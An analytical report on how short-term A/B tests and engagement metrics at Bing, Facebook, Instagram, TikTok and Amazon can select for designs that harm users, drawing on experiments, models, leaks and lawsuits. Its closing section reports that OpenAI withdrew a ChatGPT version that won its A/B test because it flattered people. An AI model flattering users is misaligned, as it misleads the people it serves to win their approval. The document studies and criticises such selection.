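Meta uses past experiments to train a model that predicts long-term changes in new tests, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a 2026 case study by Day and colleagues. The past experiments serve as instruments because random assignment shifts users' early behaviour for reasons unrelated to their free time or enthusiasm, and the model learns from these shifts.

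### What an index selects for

In the earlier example of two app designs, A won a one-week test by 0.51 to 0.50, and the habit-forming B won an eight-week test by 0.57 to 0.51. Suppose the company predicts the week-eight return rate with an index that starts from the week-one rate and adds 0.7 percentage points for every 1% of users who open the app in the evening without a prompt. After one week, 10% of B's users do this and none of A's do. The predicted rate is therefore 0.57 for B and 0.51 for A, so the company can choose B after one week instead of eight.

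A good index lets a company use short tests to select designs for their long-term effects. The company can run eight one-week tests in the time one eight-week test would take, and each can favour designs for their effects on users over eight weeks. The click predictor inside the product still predicts only immediate clicks. The index would also detect early signs that people are tiring of a product, so the company can use it to select against designs that wear users out as well as for designs that form habits. Even if every assumption holds, selecting on the index is good for users only to the extent that the outcome it predicts is good for them.

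A company resembles a long-horizon learner more closely if it refits its index. It launches the version with the highest index and later refits the index on that version's users. This is much the same cycle as that of the retrained recommender Carroll, Foote and colleagues analysed, except that the company compares whole products instead of single items and makes far fewer comparisons.

A bad index selects for something else. Write the index's estimate for a change as

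$$I = \tau + g,$$

where $\tau$ is its true long-term effect and $g$ is the part of the prediction that never comes true. Choosing the highest $I$ favours a high $\tau$ and a high $g$ alike. If the two are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero and vary equally across the changes a company tries, then on average half of a winner's predicted gain is $g$. Repeating the test would expose a lucky draw of users, but it won't expose $g$, because the weekly notification raises day-7 activity every time. Only an experiment that runs until the outcome arrives can separate the two.

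## Does judging by retention protect users or exploit them?

One view is that long-term retention reflects how well a product treats its users. People leave products that treat them badly, so a company that measures for long enough will find that clickbait and nagging reduce retention, and will drop them in its own interest. The opposing view is that people also return out of habit, because their friends expect them to, or because they have no better alternative. A company that selects for return visits therefore also selects for features that strengthen these reasons for returning, and longer tests only make the selection more accurate.

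If judging by retention protects users, a harmful design's numbers should look good for a while and then turn bad, but if it exploits them, the numbers can stay good for years.

### Tests in which the early result was wrong

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked better next to the results. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by their short-term measures.

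Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{Queries}}{\text{Month}} = \frac{\text{Users}}{\text{Month}} \times \frac{\text{Sessions}}{\text{User}} \times \frac{\text{Queries}}{\text{Session}}$$

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose a person has 20 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, and worse results change this to 19 sessions with 2.4 queries. Total queries rise from 40 to 45.6, or 14%, although the person comes back less often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user the company's key metric to raise, on the optimistic view that satisfied users return more often.

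Bing also degraded its results on purpose, in a 47-day test with 2.2 million users in early 2011 that Song, Shi and Fu (2013) describe in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. The treatment group got an older, weaker ranking program, which changed the top ten results for nearly every query, though often only in the lower positions. Sessions per user rose for three days and then declined, though the decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Queries per session were more than 2% higher on the first day and stayed about 1% higher for the first two weeks.

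Over the whole test, people in the treatment arm searched on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 in the control arm, a difference of about 0.3%. People in the treatment arm were no more likely to abandon Bing altogether. The effect was much larger among the roughly 5,000 of them who first saw a badly degraded result after the third week. Their daily sessions fell by 5% within days and by as much as 20% later. They also began to use Bing for easier tasks. The share of their queries that looked for a known website rose from about 40% to as much as 64%.

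The damage did reduce retention, and a test of ordinary length could have detected the drop. But a clearly worse product reduced active days by an average of a third of one percent, even though people can switch search engines in seconds. A harmful design that also gave people some reason to come back could easily offset a loss of that size.

Three other tests, from Facebook and YouTube, took longer to change direction.

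| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking | Activity higher on most measures after 1 month, with impressions up about 0.4% | Activity lower after 2 years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time recovered by 3 months and rose above the holdout's |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher after a year |

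Facebook calls the first of these its minimal integrity holdout. It randomly chose a group of users and left some of the terms that push down low-quality posts out of their ranking formula. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to carry advertising, made the most difference. An analyst who checked the results after one month would have concluded that protecting people from clickbait reduces activity, and a company trusting that result might have removed the protection for everyone.

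The evidence for these three tests is weaker than for Bing. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month Facebook figure from a leaked document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and they don't say how large the later drop was. The YouTube figures come from a YouTube executive quoted in a business book. Meta's analytics team published the notification result, which Sigerson and colleagues summarize without effect sizes. Still, all three results point the same way, and companies act as though they believe them. Most platforms give quality substantial weight in ranking, even where this reduces engagement in the short run.

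Later work on Instagram also suggests that a company can send fewer notifications without losing engagement. Meta (2022) reports that it began choosing notifications by their "incremental impact" instead of by how likely people were to click. The number of notifications fell substantially, but engagement did not. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further reduction, with higher engagement rates, from sending a more varied mix. People presumably welcome fewer interruptions, but the 2022 method keeps the notifications that most change what people do, so it selects more precisely for influence.

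### How often the sign changes

Most participants in the August 2026 industry workshop considered reversals rare. The participants thought that the public literature overstates how common they are because surprising results are more likely to get published. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Google has found that the short-run effect usually gives the right direction. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

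Microsoft's statement is compatible with the degraded search test, because the early rise in sessions there never reached significance in the cumulative figures. The standard for a reversal is also strict, so a change that looks clearly good for two weeks and then fades to a small, uncertain loss does not count as one. Reversals can also be detected only if someone keeps measuring, and most tests end within weeks. Facebook's holdout turned negative at some point between one month and two years, so even Netflix's two-month tests might have missed a similar change.

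Even if only one in a hundred of Google's 4,781 search launches in 2023 had a long-term effect opposite to its short-term one, that would be about 48 changes in a year.

Participants in the 2024 workshop named three areas where reversals are more common. One is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Another is pricing tests in which the time between booking and travel distorts the early results. The third, changes to content quality or relevance, bears most directly on manipulation. Many participants had found that low-quality items attract more engagement. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to the limit of what the site allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. The optimistic view therefore has support for clickbait and similar content, provided the company waits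 for long-term results.

Elsewhere, longer measurement seldom overturns a short-term winner. This could be because most winners are good for people, or because harmful winners also keep bringing people back. A long test that finds no reversal shows that retention stayed up, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The same ambiguity applies to ranking by engagement, which has perhaps the largest lasting effect of any ranking choice. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show much higher long-run retention than people with chronological feeds. In a Twitter holdout that began in 2016, people with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, their average time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.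 These results could mean that ranked feeds serve people better or that people find them harder to stop using.

A design that holds people for longer can be better for them in one respect and worse in another. The chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the ordinary feed's ranking also took quality into account.

### How use and welfare can come apart

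In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider a platform that cares only about its users' happiness but judges their happiness by what they do. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

In this model, each person has two selves. The impulsive self, called system 1, reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective self, system 2, thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the person really wants. People scroll through items one at a time. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

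The reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability $q$. Time spent on an item also costs $W$, the value of doing something else. The visit therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, the person gains $v - W$ per item. In the second, which lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, the person has had enough but keeps scrolling, and loses $W$ per item. The expected value of a visit is

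$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},$$

and its expected length is

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self does not open the app. Here is an invented example with $v = 1.4$ and $W = 1$.

| Version | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 3.0 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.917 | 0.50 | 13 | 3.8 |
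| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 (no visit) | 0 (would be −1.7) |

An A/B test that measured session length would score the second and third versions equally, because both raise it from 11 items to 13. But one makes the person better off, while the other removes two thirds of the value of a visit. The last row shows what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". As the product gets harder to put down, use rises steadily, then drops to zero because the person knows what will happen after opening the app and stays away.

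The model partly supports the optimistic view. Session length is misleading, but the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits carry some information about welfare. A user stops returning if a design makes visits worse than nothing, but above that cutoff the same person returns whether a visit is worth 3.8 or 1.0. Across many users the cutoff is more gradual, because people value their time differently and some will leave sooner than others. A company that tracked how many people return could then notice a loss that longer sessions would hide in total time spent. This favours metrics like Bing's sessions per user over metrics like minutes watched.

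How much the floor protects users depends on two conditions. The first is that the reflective self opens the app. In the basic model it always does, but a notification or an evening habit can presumably lead someone to open an app automatically. To the extent that this happens, return visits have the same defect as session length.

For retention to protect users, they also need somewhere better to go. In the last row of the table, suppose $W$ falls from 1 to 0.8 because the alternatives get worse. The expected value of a visit rises from −1.7 to about 1.5, and the person comes back, although the product is just as hard to put down as before. Both arms of a test face the same alternatives, so this change doesn't by itself favour one version. But the alternatives do determine how badly a company can treat people before retention suffers. A search engine with close rivals has less room to treat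 people badly than a social network that all of someone's friends use.

Social pressure can keep people using a product they would prefer didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that college students wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram alone, but on average would pay to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. An ordinary A/B test can't detect this, because a person's friends stay on the platform whichever arm that person is in.

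The optimistic view also has a formal model. In Ma's model of users who arrive and leave, a new algorithm raises the number of users in the long run if and only if it raises the average quality of recommendations. But this follows from the assumption that recommendations affect who leaves only through their quality. Ma's examples of quality include click-through and completion rates, so a recommender that raised these by exploiting impulses would count as a good one. The theorem shows that two measures of behaviour agree in the long run, but not that either agrees with users' welfare.

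Use and welfare can also diverge when users have no self-control problem. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform where most people like popular content, a minority would get more from niche content, and the platform doesn't know at first which users are which. If it recommends whatever is most likely to get a response, it can fall far short of the value it could deliver, because people often accept a passable item when they aren't shown a better one. A policy that starts with a mix of popular and niche items does better, and its results approach the best possible for both engagement and welfare as the platform becomes more forward-looking. Patience helps users here because the platform can learn what they like, but learning more about behaviour doesn't remove the conflict within the person in the potato chip model.

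### Experiments that measure use and welfare together

The best-known attempt to measure such a conflict is *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. In a randomized experiment, they paid some smartphone users to cut down on social media for a limited time. These users continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests social media use is partly a habit. Other participants got a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Setting limits was optional, but this group still reduced their use substantially, which suggests they had been using their phones more than they wanted to.

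Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and used it to attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. The figure depends on the model, and the experiment compared people with and without incentives and limits, so it cannot show which design features are responsible. But if the figure is even roughly right, a company that chooses designs by time spent counts a good deal of unwanted use as success. Kleinberg and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Members of Facebook's long-running group without ads spent more time on the site but did not value it detectably more, which suggests a similar gap between how much people use a product and how much they value it.

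Companies have also measured welfare in their own tests and mostly found little effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change that favoured "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being between users who got the change and a six-month holdout group. The share reporting the highest satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%. When Instagram hid the number of likes, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being did not change.

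These results count against the idea that a typical ranking change does serious harm to the average user within months. They are less informative about selection over many rounds. A common rule of thumb says that to detect an effect of $d$ standard deviations reliably, a test needs about

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people per arm. For an effect of 0.05 this is 6,400 people, and for an effect of 0.001 it is 16 million. A platform records return visits for every user automatically, but it has to ask people how they feel, and most won't answer. So it can detect a gain of a tenth of a percent in visits while missing a small loss in well-being from the same change. If a hundred launches each lowered well-being by 0.001 standard deviations, the total loss would be 0.1, and no single test would have shown it.

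A cumulative holdout could measure the total effect of many changes. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes only about 1,600 survey answers per arm, so a well-being survey of a large holdout is one of the easier ways to check whether years of selection have hurt people. The average can still hide harm to a minority. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

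### Asking people what they want

Many companies try to bring users' judgments into ranking directly. They ask a small random sample of users a question about a particular post or video, train a model to predict the answer, and add the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys. One said that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they account for only around 4% of the variation.

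The wording of a survey strongly affects the answers. Participants in the workshop often got different answers if they asked people whether a post made them angry than if they asked whether it would anger others. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that most answers cluster at the top of the scale. YouTube once used a scale with only one negative option and four positive ones, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

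A company can also choose survey wording that gives the result it wants. According to former employees, Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. Several platforms reported that the predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, while others did not. If a company tries many questions and keeps the one that best predicts retention, it is unclear whether the survey still measures anything else.

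In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 study, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users of a large video feed in 18 countries one of three survey questions. They tested how much the answers to each question helped predict whether the person would watch videos the next day. The model without survey answers already included each person's activity over 28 days and on the same day.

| Question | Answers | Correct next-day predictions |
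|---|---|---|
| No survey | – | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, and it helped most with people about whom the platform had little data. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that it captures an intention that the other questions miss, which seems right. But people can intend to return without wishing to, just as a smoker who would love to quit can truthfully say that another cigarette tomorrow is very likely. The question doesn't distinguish people who look forward to coming back from people who merely know that they will.

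Given a person's recent activity, their rating of whether a video was "worth your time" did not improve predictions of whether they would return the next day. This is some evidence against the claim that next-day retention measures how well a product treats people, but it is weak, because a single video rarely decides whether anyone returns, and dissatisfaction may take months to build up.

Meta then trained a model to predict who would answer "likely" or "very likely", and used it to move videos up or down the feed. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Reported content fell by 1.36%, about 45 times the percentage gain in sessions. Negative feedback fell by about 1.5% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

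This suggests that the change did more for users than bring them back, since people presumably report and dismiss what they dislike. It's less clear that the survey question was responsible. The model's inputs included indicators of negative feedback, so it could rank disliked videos lower regardless of what the survey added. A third arm with a model trained on "worth your time" would have helped to settle this, but Bakhshi and colleagues don't report one.

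Bakhshi and colleagues are fairly careful about how far their results go. Their October 2025 preprint presented the question as a way to capture longer-term intentions and long-term satisfaction. The published version refers to next-day return and a "short horizon", and states that the results do not by themselves establish longer-run value to users, although the title still includes "Long-Term User Value".

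In that test, every reported measure improved, so the company never had to choose between them. A survey protects people from selection on retention only when the survey and retention disagree and the company follows the survey. That is more likely with a question like "worth your time", because its answers do more than predict who will come back. A company that chooses its surveys by how well they predict retention would discard this question. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

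## What do company records show about designs kept or dropped on engagement numbers?

A measure of user welfare helps only if the company will give up some engagement for it. Companies seldom publish what they decided when welfare and engagement conflicted, so most of the public evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits and testimony. The people who released this evidence usually wanted to prove something, and few of the lawsuits have reached a verdict.

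### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

One of the clearest cases began with surveys in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article that drew on an internal summary of the results, reported that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers therefore trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

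In the test, people saw less of this material but opened Facebook less often, and the team cited the drop in visits as its reason for trying another approach. The next version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook launched it.

The team used the number of sessions as a guardrail here and looked for as much protection as it could get without losing any sessions. This approach has some merit, because Bing treats sessions per user as a sign of satisfaction, and a reader can enjoy a post that is bad for the world. But Facebook's integrity holdout suggests that the drop in engagement from demoting bad content can disappear within two years, and a company that rejects a change after a short test would not see that recovery.

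### Instagram's break reminder

In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland over harm to young users. One witness, George Volichenko, had worked as a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023. His job included measuring how many teenagers used "Take a Break", an opt-in tool that prompts a ten-minute pause once a session passes a set length.

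Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports Volichenko's testimony that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up the features against excessive use. Fewer than 0.165% turned on the break reminder and then took the break. Someone proposed turning the reminder on by default, but Meta refused because it expected its core metrics to fall. Volichenko said staff feared large declines that several levels of leadership would have to report upwards and explain.

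The account contains no A/B test of the default. The company rejected the design before any user saw it, because it expected a loss on the metric. Selection needs a supply of different versions. If staff don't propose or test designs that they expect to lower the numbers, the test results will look like a fair contest among the versions that remain. The company may also have overestimated the loss, since users could dismiss the reminder with one tap, and a small test would have shown whether it had.

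Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, gave a possible reason for the fear. He testified that performance reviews and pay for people on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, according to Ortutay (2026), *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*. He called the reminder "designed to fail" and compared it to an airbag that drivers have to turn on for every trip. Béjar left the company for the last time in 2021, before Volichenko started there, so their accounts cover different years. Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety.

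Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also defended the company's record. When told that employees had limited how much teen safety data reached him, he called this "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If they did, the executives overseeing launches can see the engagement numbers clearly but only some of the evidence of harm.

Meta settled on August 26, less than ten days into the trial and before the jury had decided any of this, and admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) adds a separate agreement with Texas, for a total of about $18 billion. Meta also accepted far stronger measures than the one it had declined. Meta (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn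 off, default blocks at night and muted notifications during school hours.

In the same statement, Meta argues that the measures will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This argument suits Meta, but the problem is real, because a teenager who reaches the limit on one app can open another. A company that acts alone may lose some of the time teenagers spend on its app without protecting them much. The settlement partly addresses this by making $5.3 billion of the payment depend on whether TikTok and Snap agree to comparable changes and contributions.

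### TikTok's screen-time tools

TikTok tested its tools, and the tests had an unusual guardrail. Massachusetts quotes internal documents about these tests in its *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), which it amended in July 2026. These remain allegations, and Massachusetts, as the plaintiff, chose the quotations.

In September 2021, staff sought approval for a dashboard that would show people how long they had spent in the app. Leaders set a guardrail of "a maximum 5% drop in stay time" for minors. It limited how much a safety feature could reduce use, whereas guardrails normally keep new features from harming users. Staff did not expect to reach the limit, because the dashboard only informed people. The dashboard had no effect on minors' use.

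TikTok later added a prompt that appears after a teenager has spent 60 minutes in the app in one day. To continue, the teenager enters the passcode 1234, which the prompt displays. The company considered letting users set their own code but decided this would create too much "friction". According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, an internal presentation listed three measures of success. The first was public trust gained through media coverage, and none was less time in the app.

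In a March 2023 A/B test of TikTok's prompt, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). Massachusetts blacked out the result, but Kentucky's lawyers redacted a similar filing badly, and reporters could read the hidden text. TikTok launched the prompt and advertised it to parents as a daily limit. A spokesperson told the reporters that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context.

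TikTok knew that around 40% of teenagers spent more than two hours a day in the app. By a rough calculation, bringing all of them down to one hour would lower the average for all teenagers by at least 24 minutes, or 22% of 108.5 minutes. A prompt that worked as a 60-minute limit would therefore have cut average use by more than four times the dashboard's 5% guardrail.

The state describes several other decisions.

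| Change | What staff expected or measured | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A feed not based on the user's past behaviour | Less compulsive use, but a "negative business impact" | The chief executive blocked it |
| A mandatory 15-minute break | Users had asked for stricter controls | TikTok did not adopt it |
| Muting notifications at night for teenagers | High impact for little effort | TikTok launched it after almost a year and a half |
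| "Refresh", a button to reset the feed | A possible cost to the business | TikTok launched it after asking staff for ways to limit its use |
| Removing a beauty filter from livestreams | Viewers engaged less and creators streamed less | TikTok kept the filter |

The reset also lasted only 200 videos. After that, the system again took account of what the person had watched before. For someone trying to escape a run of upsetting videos, this was the same history that had led to them.

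If Massachusetts describes these decisions fairly, TikTok's process selected among safety tools as well as ordinary features, and tools tended to fail if they noticeably reduced the time people spent on the app. A limit on lost time can have this effect even if nobody wants useless safety tools. Still, some of the quoted staff plainly understood the effect. In one discussion, staff considered how to offer a reset with limited adoption "by design" while credibly telling outsiders that the company was addressing their concerns.

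### How testing spreads manipulative interfaces

Dark patterns are interface designs, such as a hard-to-find cancel button, that benefit a company by steering people into choices they might not otherwise make. Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns*, trace them to old retail tricks, research on nudging people's decisions, and growth hacking, in which a company makes a team responsible for raising user numbers through any quick experiment that works.

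A growth team that wants to raise a number such as subscriptions uses A/B tests to compare different wordings, colours and defaults. The test counts the people who subscribe but not those who misunderstood what they were agreeing to, so a confusing page can win even if no designer meant to confuse anyone. Subscriptions rise within days, while trust falls slowly and the loss is hard to attribute to one page. Narayanan and colleagues therefore want companies to judge designs by more than short-term metrics.

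Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) by offering Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. On a neutral page, 11.3% accepted, compared with 25.8% when the page used mild dark patterns and 41.9% when it used aggressive ones. Few honest improvements to a page would more than double its sales, so a company that tries even one mild dark pattern is likely to see it win an A/B test. The aggressive version made people angry but the mild one caused little backlash, which suggests that a guardrail on complaints would remove the worst designs and leave the mild ones.

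Other companies then copy the winning designs without ever running the test themselves. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) surveyed about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 instances of dark patterns, and identified 22 outside firms that sold such designs ready-made.

The best-documented cancellation process is the one for Amazon Prime, which the company called "Iliad" after Homer's epic. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in its 2023 complaint that members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to leave. After Amazon introduced Iliad, cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017, according to leaked data that Kim reported for Business Insider in 2022. A fall after a launch is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, but it shows what a team watching retention would have seen, and a retention figure doesn't separate members who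 want to stay from those who gave up trying to cancel.

The Commission also alleged that Prime's leaders slowed, avoided and undid changes that would have reduced accidental sign-ups, because those changes hurt revenue. Before the trial in September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking people's billing details before disclosing the terms. Days into the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It said that it and its executives had always followed the law.

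### Ignorance, knowledge and refusal

A company might keep a design because its numbers are good, without understanding why. It might keep the design despite knowing that it causes harm. Or it might refuse to launch a change that would protect people. All three would move a product in a similar direction, but only the first fits the idea of manipulation that nobody plans.

The records provide the strongest evidence that companies refused design changes. Volichenko described one refusal under oath, another appears in Facebook's own summary, and Massachusetts quotes TikTok's documents on several more. The evidence that companies kept designs they knew were harmful is fairly strong for Amazon. For TikTok's beauty filters, it is so far limited to a state's allegations, though these include an internal document on the "high risk" to under-18s.

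Cases where a company kept a design for its engagement numbers without understanding its effects are harder to find, and in the best example the company later learned what they were. In 2018, Facebook gave comments and reshares more weight in its ranking formula to encourage contact between friends. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites leaked documents in which staff found that publishers and political parties had turned to outrage because it now spread further. Nobody seems to have intended this. But the company knew by 2020, and according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend one remedy broadly if it greatly reduced the interaction the formula was meant to raise. A Facebook vice-president replied that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that the company had a team to track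 this down.

The way these documents became public may make companies seem to know about harmful designs more often than they do. Claims of deception depend heavily on what a company knew, so lawyers search millions of messages for signs of knowledge. If a confusing page wins a test and no one asks why, there is no message to find. Suppose 1,000 harmful designs win their tests, and in 50 cases an employee notices the harm and writes about it. The court record could then include only cases in which the company knew, even though it was unaware of the harm in 95% of the 1,000.

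We also can't learn much from lawsuits about how common such decisions are. Google alone launches thousands of search changes a year, while the public record for the whole industry contains perhaps a few dozen decisions. Nobody sues over protective changes that reduce engagement, though companies do make them, as YouTube did when it demoted tabloid-style videos.

Companies, for their part, limit which records become public. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that TikTok has sought to keep details of its operations from public view, and that many documents in the state cases are sealed or heavily redacted. A settlement also stops more evidence from coming out in court. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Zuckerberg never had to testify in Oakland. Employees who have seen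 colleagues' messages used in court may also write less down, which would make company decisions look more innocent in future records than they were.

### Withholding a protection in order to measure it

In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop showing people long runs of harmful content. It kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to test whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of engagement. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report on a sealed internal document about the case.

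The holdout included a 16-year-old boy from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos his account had received in his last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes its rules allowed, such as sadness or mental-health struggles, and that almost 10% broke its rules. The reviewers wrote that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design" (quoted in Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).

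Nobody can tell from one case whether the new algorithm would have saved him. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether it reduced signs of distress or exposure to such videos, but the published accounts mention only a comparison of engagement and don't give its result. TikTok did launch the change for the other 90%.

New York has since added the holdout to its lawsuit. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some people with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. TikTok also said that it, like most companies, regularly tests new features. It settled a similar case with Alabama in September 2026 for up to $300 million, while New York's and others are still pending.

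New York also alleges that TikTok ran placebo tests of the Refresh button in 2023. Thousands of users, including children, pressed the button and wrongly believed their feed had changed. The company then compared how long they stayed and the effect on advertising revenue. A product manager objected in an internal chat that the feature was meant to give people transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". This seems worse than an ordinary holdout in one respect, because the users had asked for help and TikTok led them to think they had received it.

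Safety changes should sometimes have a holdout, because a company that gives a protection to everyone at once can't tell whether it works, and some protections fail or backfire. Facebook's integrity holdout also left people with less protection, but it produced some of the best evidence that protection is worthwhile in the long run. Critics can also be inconsistent. In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that people often disapprove of randomized comparisons of two policies even when they would accept giving either one to everyone.

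Under a principle called equipoise, medical researchers may assign people to the arms of a trial at random only while there is real doubt about which arm is better for the participants. TikTok's doubt, according to Bloomberg, was about engagement. Without their agreement, people in the holdout bore a risk so that the company could learn what it stood to lose.

The size of the group is also hard to justify. By the $16/d^2$ rule of thumb, fifteen million people per arm are enough to detect an effect of about 0.001 standard deviations. With 150,000 people per arm, TikTok could still have detected an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, and the other 99% of the holdout would have had the new algorithm.

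Rare harms need more people, but still not 15 million. If a harm befalls 10 in 100,000 users and a protection halves that rate, then with $p$ as the average rate in the two arms and $\delta$ as the difference between them, the test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.000075}{0.00005^2} \approx 480{,}000$$

people per arm, about a thirtieth of what TikTok used. A company could also end the test as soon as the benefit is clear, as medical trials do, or introduce the protection over a few weeks so that nobody waits long. Excluding minors would spare the people most at risk, though the company would then learn least about the group it most needs to protect.

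### What companies have to disclose

Users rarely learn that they are in a test, and US research rules on consent mostly don't cover a company's own experiments. In August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok why it had put minors in the control groups and called on it to release the full review. They used the case to argue for the Kids Online Safety Act. That bill had passed a Senate committee that month, but Reddick reports that it was unlikely to become law in the current session. The DETOUR Act of 2019, which Congress has never passed, would have required large platforms to get consent for behavioural experiments, disclose them regularly and set up review boards.

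Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which took effect in July 2025, requires platforms to publish descriptions and results of product experiments on 1,000 or more users. In the European Union, rules in force since October 2025 let approved researchers request internal data, such as A/B test results, from the largest platforms to study risks to society.

Rules like these could reveal a holdout of 15 million people or a prompt that saved 90 seconds a day, but not the decision on Instagram's break reminder, because according to Volichenko, Meta rejected making the reminder a default without needing a test.

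## Does the same selection shape chatbots?

Chatbot companies choose between versions much as social networks do. In April 2025 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT that had done well in its A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

A chatbot test may compare two trained models, two system prompts, or a product with and without a feature such as memory of earlier conversations. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Because a chatbot writes every reply itself, while a recommender picks from posts other people wrote, changing one line of the system prompt can alter the chatbot's manner in all conversations, including ones the engineers didn't anticipate.

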